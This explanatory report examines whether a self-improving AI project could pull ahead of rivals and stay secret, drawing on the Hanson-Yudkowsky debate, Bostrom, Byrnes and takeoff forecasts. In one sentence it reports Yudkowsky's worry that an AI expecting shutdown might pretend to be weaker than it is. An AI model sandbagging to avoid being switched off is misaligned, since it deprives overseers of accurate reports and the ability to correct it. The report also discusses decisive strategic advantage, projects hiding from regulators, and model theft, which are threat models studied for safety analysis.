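# Could a self-improving AI project stay secret? Local and global takeoff, and the time left for others to intervene

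## What local, global and secret takeoff mean

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as a human to AI far beyond human ability. Some writers expect it to happen inside a single project, which would leave every other company and country behind. Others expect many projects to go through it together, copying and selling improvements. A takeoff inside one organisation could run for some time before outsiders knew about it, which matters to anyone who wants a say in the outcome.

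Both expectations depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps improve AI, the resulting system is better at that work, and the cycle repeats. The term covers systems that write a successor from scratch or design a better chip, as well as those that edit their own code.

### Good's explosion and the factor k

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. He wanted this to happen, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

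Good's argument does not rule out that each gain makes the next one harder to find, in which case the machines could keep improving forever without getting very far. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the size of the return on each improvement as the open problem. He also thinks the argument requires less than Good assumed, because an AI that is very good at AI research could start the process even if it remained poor at other things, such as charming people.

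Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile could split an atom and release more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron led to. In the AI version, k is the average number of further improvements of the same size that each improvement yields.

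When k is below 1, the process dies out. One improvement eventually leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) improvements, counting itself, so the total is two when k is 0.5. When k exceeds 1, growth sustains itself. If k is 1.5, one improvement leads to about 58 new ones in the tenth round, and each later round brings more than the one before.

Growth that sustains itself can be slow or fast. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. It grew that slowly because the reaction could not sustain itself without the neutrons that came out late, about 0.6% of the total. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, some 1,200 times as fast.

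In AI research, experiments take time, training runs take longer, and a new chip factory takes years. A software intelligence explosion avoids the wait for new factories because it comes from better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Models of that case use a quantity related to k called the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is above 1, progress can accelerate without new hardware.

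Yudkowsky describes what would happen in each range of k. Well below 1, self-improvement dies out, and an AI as bright as a great mathematician may not be worth its running costs. Slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, and no single system contributes more than a small fraction of the total. Far above 1, with short delays, the first system to sustain the loop becomes far more capable than everything else. Yudkowsky adds that this is not an argument by analogy. Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, but nobody has a theory that good about improving an AI. The k for research can also change over time, starting above 1 and falling below it as the easy discoveries run out.

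In this report, an intelligence explosion means a period in which AI systems do most AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. A takeoff is the change in AI ability that this process might produce.

### How fast, how many, and who knows

The dispute over whether one project or many would drive takeoff took its present form in 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that one hand-coded AI (as opposed to a human brain copied into software) would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He put that chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. In 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street, they debated whether the first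 movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* reports that the audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson 33 to 32 afterwards.

Hanson's sentence about the suddenly powerful AI combines three questions. "Suddenly" is about speed, the existence of only one such AI is about locality, and "without warning" is about what other people know. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other two.

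Speed is a matter of the calendar: how many days, months or years pass between human-level AI and AI far beyond it.

In a local takeoff, nicknamed "foom", one project pulls far ahead of all the others. In a global takeoff, many projects share, sell or copy improvements, and none gets far ahead. The lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present ability, conveniently measured in months. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough to let it impose its will on everyone else.

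A local takeoff requires rivals not to learn how the leader's system works. In Yudkowsky's sketch of an extremely local takeoff, the leading projects keep most of their research to themselves, so nobody can copy it. Rivals may still know how good the leader's system is, so a takeoff can be local without being secret.

An advantage can be both local and public, as the American lead in nuclear weapons was. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. For nearly all of that time the world knew that one country had the weapon, but knowing this was not enough for another country to build one. An AI company could have the same kind of advantage if it published the test results of every new model while guarding the model itself and the methods behind it.

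Hanson invented an example of a takeoff that is both local and secret. In the post that opens the 2013 collection, Hanson asks the reader to imagine a venture capitalist reviewing the business plan of UberTool, a firm that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The firm plans to sell a few minor patents, keep the main improvements in-house, and go on improving until its costs are so low that it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson meant this to sound far-fetched. Even in this example the secrecy is only partial, because the investors have read the plan.

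A takeoff can also be global and fast. In earlier work Hanson modelled an economy in which computers run copies of human brains as skilled workers, and found that it would double within months. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. Thousands of firms could take part in that growth without any of them working in secret, though people might still find it too fast to follow.

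Secrecy can also make a takeoff look faster than it is. In the discussion under a 2025 essay, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, one reply points out that progress may be smooth inside a company but look jumpy from outside. Suppose a company releases a model once a year. If ability on some scale doubles every six months, each release is four times as good as the last. If the doubling time then falls to two months and the company still releases once a year, the next release is 64 times as good. The public sees that whole increase on release day, after the staff have watched it build up through six doublings over the year.

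### Secret from whom

Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI system for its own work, whether or not the public can also use it, and it is where a secret takeoff would happen. The internal-external gap is the difference, in months or in ability, between the best model a company uses itself and the best it has released. The gap is secret when the people who would care about it do not know its size. Even a large gap can be public, since a company can announce a model that it declines to sell.

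Those people fall into at least five groups: the public, legislators, the executive branch of government, rival companies and foreign intelligence services. A company has different reasons for hiding from each, and *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists several. News of an explosion might push rivals to race harder. It might also alarm the public, who might then get the company shut down. Officials who understood what the company had might take control of it. A foreign state that stole the system could immediately close most of its gap with the company.

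So a project can be secret from some groups and known to others. A company that works closely with its government's security agencies may tell them everything while legislators and voters learn nothing. According to the essay, even a state-funded project probably wouldn't keep all the important decision-makers in that state informed. A company that fears nationalisation might talk more freely to its investors than to any official. The essay acknowledges that foreign intelligence agencies, China's in particular, would probably find out, and that governments would then have less reason to run a covert project. If a government ran one anyway, foreign spies could know more about it than the country's own citizens.

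Secrecy can also be partial. A satellite photograph can show a data centre the size of many football fields, but not what runs inside. According to the essay, the buildings used to serve weak models to customers look much like those that would house powerful internal agents. An outsider might know that a project exists, roughly how much computing power it has and who works there, and still be a year out of date about what its best system can do. The essay describes a secret intelligence explosion as somewhat unlikely but plausible enough to worry about.

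### Two senses of "safe"

Some people argue that secrecy would make a project safer. This could mean that the project is safer from interference, such as a thief copying its models, a rival sabotaging it, or a government halting it or taking it over. It could also mean that the world is safer from serious harm by the AI or the people who control it.

Engineers are usually concerned with preventing harm to the world. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, compared a safe AI to autopilot software. Autopilot programmers choose a design that lets them guarantee certain limits on the software's behaviour, even though a less constrained design would take less effort. The comparison applies whether or not other people know about the autopilot.

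Some measures protect both the company and the public, while others may protect only the company. Good locks keep thieves away from a dangerous model, which protects the company and, very likely, everyone else. A company that hides from its regulator protects itself from interference, but whether this makes the world safer depends on what the regulator would have done and on how careful the company is when nobody is watching. Yudkowsky expects that a project that checks each self-modification before allowing it will lose a lot of time to less restrained competitors. A careful project therefore has a real reason to want to be left alone, but a careless one can claim the same reason.

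Whether a takeoff is local does not determine whether the AI is friendly. In a 2008 post, Hanson wrote as though "unfriendly" meant dominating all competitors. Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than any other could still be benevolent, depending on what it wanted, and suggested "Local vs. Global Takeoff" as a better title.

### The two-year case

Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's view for the 2008 debate as a single computer going from less than human intelligence to world-conquering intelligence in a few days. In that case, outsiders could use only the measures they had arranged beforehand. If the change took several decades, ordinary politics would have time to deal with it. The two-year case lies between these two. It is a local explosion that takes about 24 months, from when AI does most of a project's research to when the project's AI is far beyond human ability.

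The 24 months are the length of the explosion, and the leader's lead over its rivals could be much shorter or much longer. Suppose the nearest rival is three months behind and moves at the same pace. Both explosions are then under way for 21 of the leader's 24 months. Whether the takeoff still counts as local depends on how much more capable a three-month lead makes the leader, and that advantage grows as progress speeds up. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival while ability doubles every six months, and eight times as capable once ability doubles every month. Yudkowsky describes an extreme case in which a seven-day lead grows large enough for the leader to shut its competitors down.

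One commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* remarked that a four-year delay, like the one between the American and Soviet nuclear tests, would be a very long time in which to drive a local intelligence explosion. If takeoff lasted two years, a project with a four-year lead would finish two years before its nearest rival began.

Outsiders have less than 24 months to respond, because they can't start until they find out. A government that learns of the explosion in its ninth month has fifteen months left, and if progress is accelerating, most of the change is still to come.

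## Whether one project can pull away from the rest

A two-year explosion would also give rival companies two years to copy, steal or rediscover what the leader had found. In 2008 Hanson expected rivals to keep up, while Yudkowsky expected the leader to leave them behind. Much of their disagreement is about how easily one project can use another's improvements.

### Why the leading country does not run away

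Economists often model growth as a process in which knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. Yudkowsky finds this puzzling because, if knowledge compounds, the country with the most should pull further ahead of the runner-up every year, and that doesn't happen.

His answer is that knowledge spreads between countries. When he wrote this in 2013, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, although Australia was more developed. At those rates, China's output would double in nine years and Australia's in 23. China could grow that fast because other countries had already produced much of the knowledge it needed, and importing knowledge costs far less than discovering it.

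Hominids, the branch of apes that led to humans, pulled away from chimpanzees because genes that improved hominid brains could not spread to chimpanzees. Better brains may also have increased the benefit of further improvements, so that the process reinforced itself. But Yudkowsky argues that this feedback alone would not have separated hominids from chimpanzees. If useful genes had passed freely among primates, chimpanzees would have received each improvement soon after hominids did.

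Progress that feeds on itself can therefore put one group far ahead or advance everyone, depending on whether the improvements spread. An AI project resembles the hominids if its rivals can't use its discoveries, and an advanced country if they can.

### Two extreme takeoffs

Yudkowsky turns this contrast into two scenarios that differ on every condition he can think of.

| Condition | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
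|---|---|---|
| Sharing of code | AI designs differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to the others | Designs converge, and AIs trade code and learned skills |
| Publication | Leading projects keep most of their research to themselves | Most of what improves any one AI comes from published research or from other AIs |
| Number of projects | A few leaders | A great many |
| Selling an innovation | The finder gains more by keeping it | The finder gains more by selling it widely |
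| Growth of a single AI | It spreads onto more hardware and still pursues one set of goals | It splits into parts with goals of their own |
| The lead late in the process | It grows enormously | It stays small, because laggards catch up cheaply |

Yudkowsky already doubted that AIs would share code in his debate with Hanson, which the two later reprinted. He argued that two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form an internal concept of it that the other couldn't read. Even two copies of the same program would need a special language to exchange what they had learned. For programs with different designs, it would be easier to relearn everything from the raw data. Yudkowsky thought the same barrier would apply to changes an AI made to its own code, which would work for few other AIs.

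Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then settle on one. There were once steam-powered cars and pneumatic tubes for mail, for example. As a standard takes hold, people who stick with an unusual design fall behind because they can't use everyone else's improvements. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared algorithms, and by 2013 this had persuaded Yudkowsky that a global takeoff was at least conceivable.

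A project might keep its discoveries secret for profit or out of caution. Hedge funds hide their trading methods so they can keep making money from them. The physicist Leo Szilard kept quiet about nuclear chain reactions because he feared what others would do with the idea.

Whether the finder sells an innovation, by contrast, depends on how much it could earn by being the only one to use it. Yudkowsky's example is the novelist Stephen King, who gains almost nothing by keeping a new book to himself and a great deal by selling it to hundreds of thousands of readers. AI innovations are like novels in the global scenario, but in the local scenario they are more like a trading method that loses its value once everyone has it.

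Yudkowsky uses the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence to show how the lead might develop in each case. In the local scenario, an AI that solves the problem goes on to build technology that nobody else can match. In the global scenario, nobody can solve 90% of it before somebody else can solve 88%. What happened fits neither description, because one team made a large jump but its lead lasted about eight months. In November 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered its AlphaFold 2 system in the field's regular contest and beat every other team by a wide margin. By July 2021 a group at the University of Washington had used DeepMind's public explanations to build a system that performed nearly as well, and DeepMind released its code that same month.

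The conditions can also occur separately. For example, a few secretive companies could build very similar systems, and one leaked document would then help all of them. A global takeoff also might not include humanity. Yudkowsky points out that AIs could trade improvements among themselves while people fell behind all of them, because human neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and can't accept new code. He compares people to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment.

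### When speed overrides everything else

In Yudkowsky's view, high enough returns to self-improvement can outweigh every other condition, so that a single project wins regardless of how many rivals it has or how much they share. He illustrates this with a case he considers too extreme to believe, in which a simple trick gives its finder superintelligence and machines that build things molecule by molecule five seconds later. The runner-up would have to find the same trick within those five seconds. The finder would also have no reason to sell it, even if a buyer offered a billion dollars in the first second, because the finder could have everything by staying silent for four more.

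The seven-day lead in his local scenario works the same way at a less extreme speed. If ability doubles every month, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as a rival one week behind. If it doubles every week, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every day, 128 times as capable.

This arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's claim for takeoffs that last seconds or days. But the five-second example also assumes that a project discovers the whole trick at once. If the trick had ten parts and several rivals already knew eight of them, two or three projects might well finish close together. The example also leaves no time for leaks. In a 24-month takeoff, a week is about 1% of the total, and a rival has time to hire away a researcher, read a stolen document or find more chips. Unless the last stretch is far faster than the rest, high returns don't guarantee a local takeoff in the two-year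 case, and the other conditions matter again.

Hanson and Yudkowsky briefly discussed a takeoff of this length in December 2008. Yudkowsky had been measuring time in sequential computer steps, about 10¹⁵ in a week for a two-gigahertz processor and about 10¹⁷ in two years. He wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local takeoff, and that keeping something secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

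In the five-second case the leader wins because nobody has time to copy it, but in the two-year case others do have time. The leader then has to prevent copying, and a project with poor security could lose its lead even if its returns were very high.

### Hanson's case that improvements spread

In the same debate Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the others. The gap widens when competitors start with very different resources, when early wins make later wins easier, and when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms buy from one another, since a winner's suppliers then gain too. With more competitors, the best is further ahead of the average but closer to the second best.

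Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added others, including how differently the competitors are designed and how directly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself. So they largely agreed on what would make a takeoff local, but disagreed about how big the important innovations would be and how fast they would leak.

Hanson thinks nearly all innovations are small. His test case in 2008 was Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before almost anyone else had them. Few projects have come closer to the imaginary UberTool company, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across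 a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky offers another explanation, that the loop was too weak. A mouse may help a researcher work faster, but it does not enlarge the researcher's brain or speed up its neurons. By contrast, an AI could use its discoveries to improve the equivalent parts of itself. Both men would have expected Engelbart to fail, so his failure doesn't tell us much about which of them is right.

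Yudkowsky and Hanson also interpret human evolution differently. The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, but humans dominate the planet. Yudkowsky infers that a modest change in a mind's design can make it enormously more capable. Hanson attributes human dominance to culture. He argues that useful discoveries accumulated once our ancestors could copy one another's behaviour reliably enough, which chimpanzees couldn't do. If Hanson is right, a new AI design matters less than access to what everybody else has learned.

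Hanson draws the same lesson from the arrival of humans, farming and industry, the three occasions on which growth suddenly sped up and stayed faster. In a 2013 blog post, collected in *Our Future* on Arjun Panickssery's website, he suggests that farming took off when long trade routes let improved seeds and animals travel, and that industry began with amateur scientists who tried out farming methods and reported the results in journals and at meetings. In each case people had found a better way to share innovations, and the gains were spread more equally each time. Three events are a small sample, and Hanson calls the evidence weak, but he prefers it to an untested theory.

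AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports Hanson's view that, judging by citations per paper, progress does not come in large lumps in any academic field. Citations measure progress only indirectly. If researchers in every field cite the year's best paper about equally often, the counts will be similar even if some of those papers were much larger advances than others.

Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. It used no human Go knowledge and played better than the versions that had. Hanson answered that one big earthquake shouldn't much change an estimate of how big earthquakes usually are, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. His statistical point is fair, but a single unusually large advance might be enough for a local takeoff.

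Hanson's remaining argument is about money. A team that finds a software improvement usually sells access to it and spends the proceeds on its next project. A team that isolates itself stops others from building on its work but gives up that revenue. Suppose a company invents a tool that doubles the speed of its research. If it sells the tool to every rival, they all speed up and the company's lead in months halves, because rivals now cover the same ground twice as fast. If it keeps the tool, each year it does research that would take its rivals two years, so it gains twelve months on them. Keeping the tool looks better until the company needs money for chips, which its rivals may be buying with revenue from their own sales. The better choice depends on how much AI progress money can buy and how much comes from ideas. The company could also keep the tool and sell the AI models it makes with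 it.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson compares the fear of one dominant AI with the prediction by Marx, Engels and others that capitalism would let a giant monopolist control each industry. Most economists now think that even unregulated firms would not grow so large, because buying something from a specialist is often cheaper than making it in-house. One of the critics Hanson quotes, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, replies that AI services may need many of the same underlying skills, so one general system would be more efficient than many narrow ones. Even if Ngo is right, several companies could each own such a system.

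### Bostrom and the decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of the local case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He describes a single project whose AI reaches the level of an ordinary person, then a "crossover" where the system itself contributes most of its further improvement, and finally the combined intellectual ability of humanity. He thought this could take minutes or days, months or years, or decades or longer, and considered the slowest pace the least likely.

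He then compares the length of the takeoff with the gap between rivals. To estimate the gap, he looks at how long one country took to match another in nuclear weapons and rockets, which was often years. If the gap is longer than the takeoff, the first project completes its takeoff before the second begins. It then has a decisive strategic advantage and can become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single power that makes the most important decisions for the whole world.

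The result depends heavily on which gap one chooses. The four-year gap between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs is twice as long as a two-year takeoff. But the United States launched a satellite in January 1958, less than four months after the Soviet Union launched the first one. Because past gaps vary this much, they can't show by themselves that only the first project matters.

Hanson replied in a 2014 essay in *Our Future*. He asks how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could improve software faster than everyone else combined. If better software makes it easier to write more software, this helps people outside the project too. He also argues that a system able to do almost any mental task would need thousands of good components, far more than a project the size of the early bomb or rocket programmes could invent. He compares this to industry, which needed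 thousands of inventions and people, spread over thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have wrongly imagined a blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the town with it.

Hanson argued in 2017 that local takeoff requires a team that starts small to become better than the rest of the world combined at some decisive task, such as inventing things or stealing resources. Machines could become much smarter than people, and do so soon, without this happening. In 2023 he added that the team would have to keep every other project from using its key innovation throughout the explosion and manage its own enormous growth without falling into disorder.

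Hanson's objection is much stronger against a very small project than against one that is already among the largest in the world. Suppose research capacity is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A team with a millionth of the world's AI computing power would then need software about a million times as efficient as everyone else's to match their combined capacity. A company with a quarter of the computing power would need software only three times as efficient. Bostrom's conclusion may also require less than Hanson assumes, because a project doesn't have to out-invent the whole world to dominate it. A lead in one kind of weapon, or in breaking into computers, might be enough.

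### A small project with a new method

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, revived the argument that a small project could pull away from the rest. His scenario is sometimes called "brain in a box in a basement".

Byrnes thinks that most of the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, runs a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The algorithm can't be very complicated, since the instructions for building a brain have to fit into the human genome. Yet brains with this design invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that AI researchers have yet to find a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning, and that a small group working on toy problems could find it.

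Byrnes expects the resulting AI to be cheap to train and run. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run an AI as capable and as fast as a human, and could even train it from scratch. Companies today often collect special data or build practice environments to teach a model a new kind of work, which takes time and leaves traces. The AI he imagines would teach itself by reading about the subject and trying things out. There might be no long period in which weaker versions were on sale and the public could watch them improve.

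One objection is that somebody would have found such a method by now if it existed. Byrnes grants that very profitable ideas rarely go unnoticed, but he cites some that did, including suitcases with wheels, Bitcoin and a redesigned baseball bat that attracted attention in 2025. The comparison is somewhat weak, because far more people are trying to improve AI than ever tried to improve suitcases. Byrnes could answer that most of them are improving large language models and few are looking for the method he has in mind.

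Other critics accept that a new method may exist but doubt that a small group in a basement would develop it first. They expect the first working version to be crude and to need much more computing power than the finished one. One estimate from the discussion of Byrnes's argument is that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, which cost about $200,000 to run in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. If the first working version were a thousand times less efficient than a brain, one training run at the 2025 price would cost $200 million, which a large company could pay but a small group could not. These critics therefore expect somebody to use a large cluster to automate much of AI research well before anyone could do it on a gaming card.

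Yudkowsky's local scenario also requires the leading project to have the idea to itself, but Byrnes thinks the missing pieces will come from researchers who put their papers and code online. The advantage would then go to whoever first saw the idea's importance and had the chips to exploit it. If the finished method ran on a gaming card, almost anyone could use a stolen copy. The basement project could still win if it went from an unimpressive demonstration to overwhelming ability in a few days, but a two-year takeoff would give the large companies plenty of time to switch methods.

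Byrnes's argument also depends partly on language models reaching a limit on how far they can improve. He thought their power came almost entirely from imitating human writing, which would make it hard for them to get much beyond existing human knowledge. They have since gone beyond it in mathematics, by proving theorems that no person had been able to prove. This doesn't rule out a better method, but it gives the leading companies a way to keep making progress without one.

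### How followers copy a leader

Rivals can shorten a lead without making any discoveries of their own. In distillation, a developer sends many questions and tasks to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't have to know how the stronger model works. It only needs access, which for a publicly sold model means paying for an account.

This gets around the problem of the two AIs and the apple. The AIs still can't read each other's internal concepts, but a language model can express its knowledge in words or computer code, and another model can learn from those. Yudkowsky expected AIs to relearn things from shared data, and saw this as a barrier to trade. When the shared data are a better model's worked answers, relearning becomes an easy way to trade.

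Distillation that keeps rivals close in ordinary times could leave them far behind in an intelligence explosion. A follower that copies a model's answers does not get the research methods behind it, so it may still need the leader's next model to advance further. Companies can also make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and hiding the reasoning that leads to an answer. Most importantly, outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. If a company keeps each new model to itself for six months and a follower then needs three months to distil it, the follower ends up where the leader was nine months earlier. The leader is then nearly three times as capable as the follower if its ability doubles every six months, and about 500 times as capable if it doubles every month.

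A rival could steal a model before its release. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, so anyone who copies them has the model. A thief with enough chips to run it would catch up with the leader that day, although the leader's next improvement would open a new gap. A spy or departing employee could also take the leader's methods, which may be more useful than the weights because they help to build later models as well. To stay far ahead during a two-year explosion, the leader would have to prevent such thefts repeatedly.

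### The conditions in 2026

The AI industry of December 2026 mixes Yudkowsky's two scenarios. Hanson was closer to the truth about the sharing of designs. The leading language models are variations on the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Developers also train them in broadly similar ways, so a technique that helps one company will often help another.

Neither man foresaw how companies would build these systems. In 2008 Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Language models turned out much closer to the idea he dismissed than to Cyc. Yudkowsky expected deep insight to matter most and rejected neural networks, which all the leading models use. Hanson was right that an AI would need to absorb an enormous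 amount of human knowledge, but language models acquired most of it through training on text.

Yudkowsky's conditions on secrecy and the number of projects largely hold. The leading companies publish little about how they train their best models, and only a few organisations can pay for the largest training runs. Each of these organisations already has a substantial share of the world's AI researchers and chips, so it needs a much smaller advantage to outrun the others than the small project in the scenario Hanson spent years arguing against.

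The evidence is split on whether AI companies will sell what they develop. They sell the use of their models to anyone who will pay, as Hanson would expect, because they need the money for chips, but they keep the weights and training methods to themselves, as Yudkowsky would expect. Selling access helps competitors keep up, since they may be able to distill any model on the market.

So far no company sells AI models that are far better than its competitors'. In a 2022 essay in *Our Future*, Hanson noted that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best, and took this as weak evidence against a local takeoff. In 2026 several companies still offer models of similar ability, and models that anyone can download are some months behind. But these comparisons cover only released models, and the models companies use internally could be further apart.

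Yudkowsky considers the most important condition to be returns high enough to turn a small lead into an enormous one. This may not be apparent until an intelligence explosion is well under way. By then, the leader may have good reason to stop selling its newest models. If it did, rivals could not distill those models and would have to rely on theft, departing staff and their own research.

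## How long a self-improvement explosion would last

A leading project that stopped selling its newest models would have to guard them until its takeoff was over. Forecasts of how long an intelligence explosion would last range from minutes to decades, partly because forecasters define its start and end differently.

### Bostrom's fraction and Christiano's test

In Bostrom's terms, the two-year case is a moderate takeoff, between a fast one that takes days and a slow one that takes decades. He modelled the growth rate of an AI's intelligence as optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, its resistance to improvement. Once the AI does most of the work of improving itself, each gain in intelligence adds to that effort, and growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly. Bostrom had no measurements of either quantity in 2014, so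 his doubts about a slow takeoff rested on his judgement of how they would change.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who revived some of Hanson's arguments in 2018, measures the speed of takeoff by the growth of the whole economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year.

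Christiano argues that people can usually build a somewhat worse version of a new technology a little earlier, and that this version is still worth a lot if the technology is enormously valuable. AI that is mediocre at improving itself should therefore arrive before AI that is great at it, and should already be speeding up growth by then. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

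Yudkowsky doubts that the economy would give this warning. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the cars work. An AI that expects people to switch it off might also pretend to be weaker than it is. And steady progress can have very uneven effects. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

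Christiano's test is also a poor guide to how long one project's explosion would last. If a company used its best systems only for its own research, they would add almost nothing to world output, so its explosion could run for two years before the economy noticeably changed. Alternatively, AI products already on sale might have produced several years of very fast growth before the explosion. The takeoff would then count as slow under Christiano's test, even if a single company went through the last part of it in two years.

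### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and several colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and a superintelligence nine months later. The superhuman coder matches the company's best programmer but finishes tasks 30 times as fast, and the company can afford to run 30 copies of it for every human researcher.

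*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario, divides the takeoff into three steps. For each step, it estimates how long the company's human researchers would need without AI help or additional computing power for training. It then estimates how many times faster the work would go with AI at the start and end of the step.

| Step | Humans alone | Speed-up during the step |
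|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to an AI as good as the best human AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times |
| From there to an AI vastly better at AI research than any human | 19 years | 25 to 250 times |
| From there to an AI vastly better than humans at every mental task | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times |

The second step would take 19 years at human speed, nine months at 25 times that speed, and four weeks at 250 times. Because the speed-up grows during the step, the simulated median fell between the last two figures, at about four months. All three steps together took about a year, slightly longer than in the scenario, with an 80% range of three months to more than seventy years.

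The range is so wide because nobody has watched people try to improve on a superhuman coder without AI help. For the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for humans alone ran from 2.4 years to a million years. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland named these human-only times as the method's biggest weakness.

Their group, AI Futures (2025), replaced the model eight months later and got a slower median takeoff. Lifland now gives a 30% chance that superintelligence will arrive less than a year after an AI that can replace all of a project's programmers, and a 60% chance that it will arrive less than three years after. With his inputs the model gave 26% and 43%, but he raised both numbers, mainly because the model leaves out some ways in which AI could speed things up. His estimates leave 30% for takeoffs of one to three years, including the two-year case,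 and 40% for longer ones. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the length of takeoff than on its starting date.

Most of the slowdown came from a new way of estimating "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. The group looked at how quickly AI had moved from ordinary to top human performance in other fields and assumed research taste would improve at a similar pace. In the older model, each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste is improving, although doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations.

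### A simple model of the doublings

How long an explosion lasts depends largely on whether successive doublings get shorter or longer. Eth and Davidson's report for the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), illustrates this with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and after two months its first two papers have doubled its efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish them in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, so progress slows down.

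We can generalize this with r, the returns to research. The model assumes that AI does all the research, that the stock of chips is fixed, and that running more AI researchers in parallel carries no penalty.

1. Efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research, so one doubling of efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Since the total grows by that factor each time, so does the amount of new research that each doubling needs.
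3. Meanwhile the chips can run twice as many AI researchers as during the previous doubling, so research goes twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes three months. That is twice as fast as in early 2025, when Eth and Davidson estimated that efficiency was doubling about every six months. If r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, and all of them together take 3 / (1 − 2^(1/r − 1)) months.

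| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Total for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 13 years | No limit |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | No limit |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 17 months | 23 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 8 months | 8 months |

When r is 1.25, every five doublings of efficiency take half of the remaining time. Efficiency reaches 32 times its starting level after almost 12 months, about 1,000 times after 17 months and a million times after 22.

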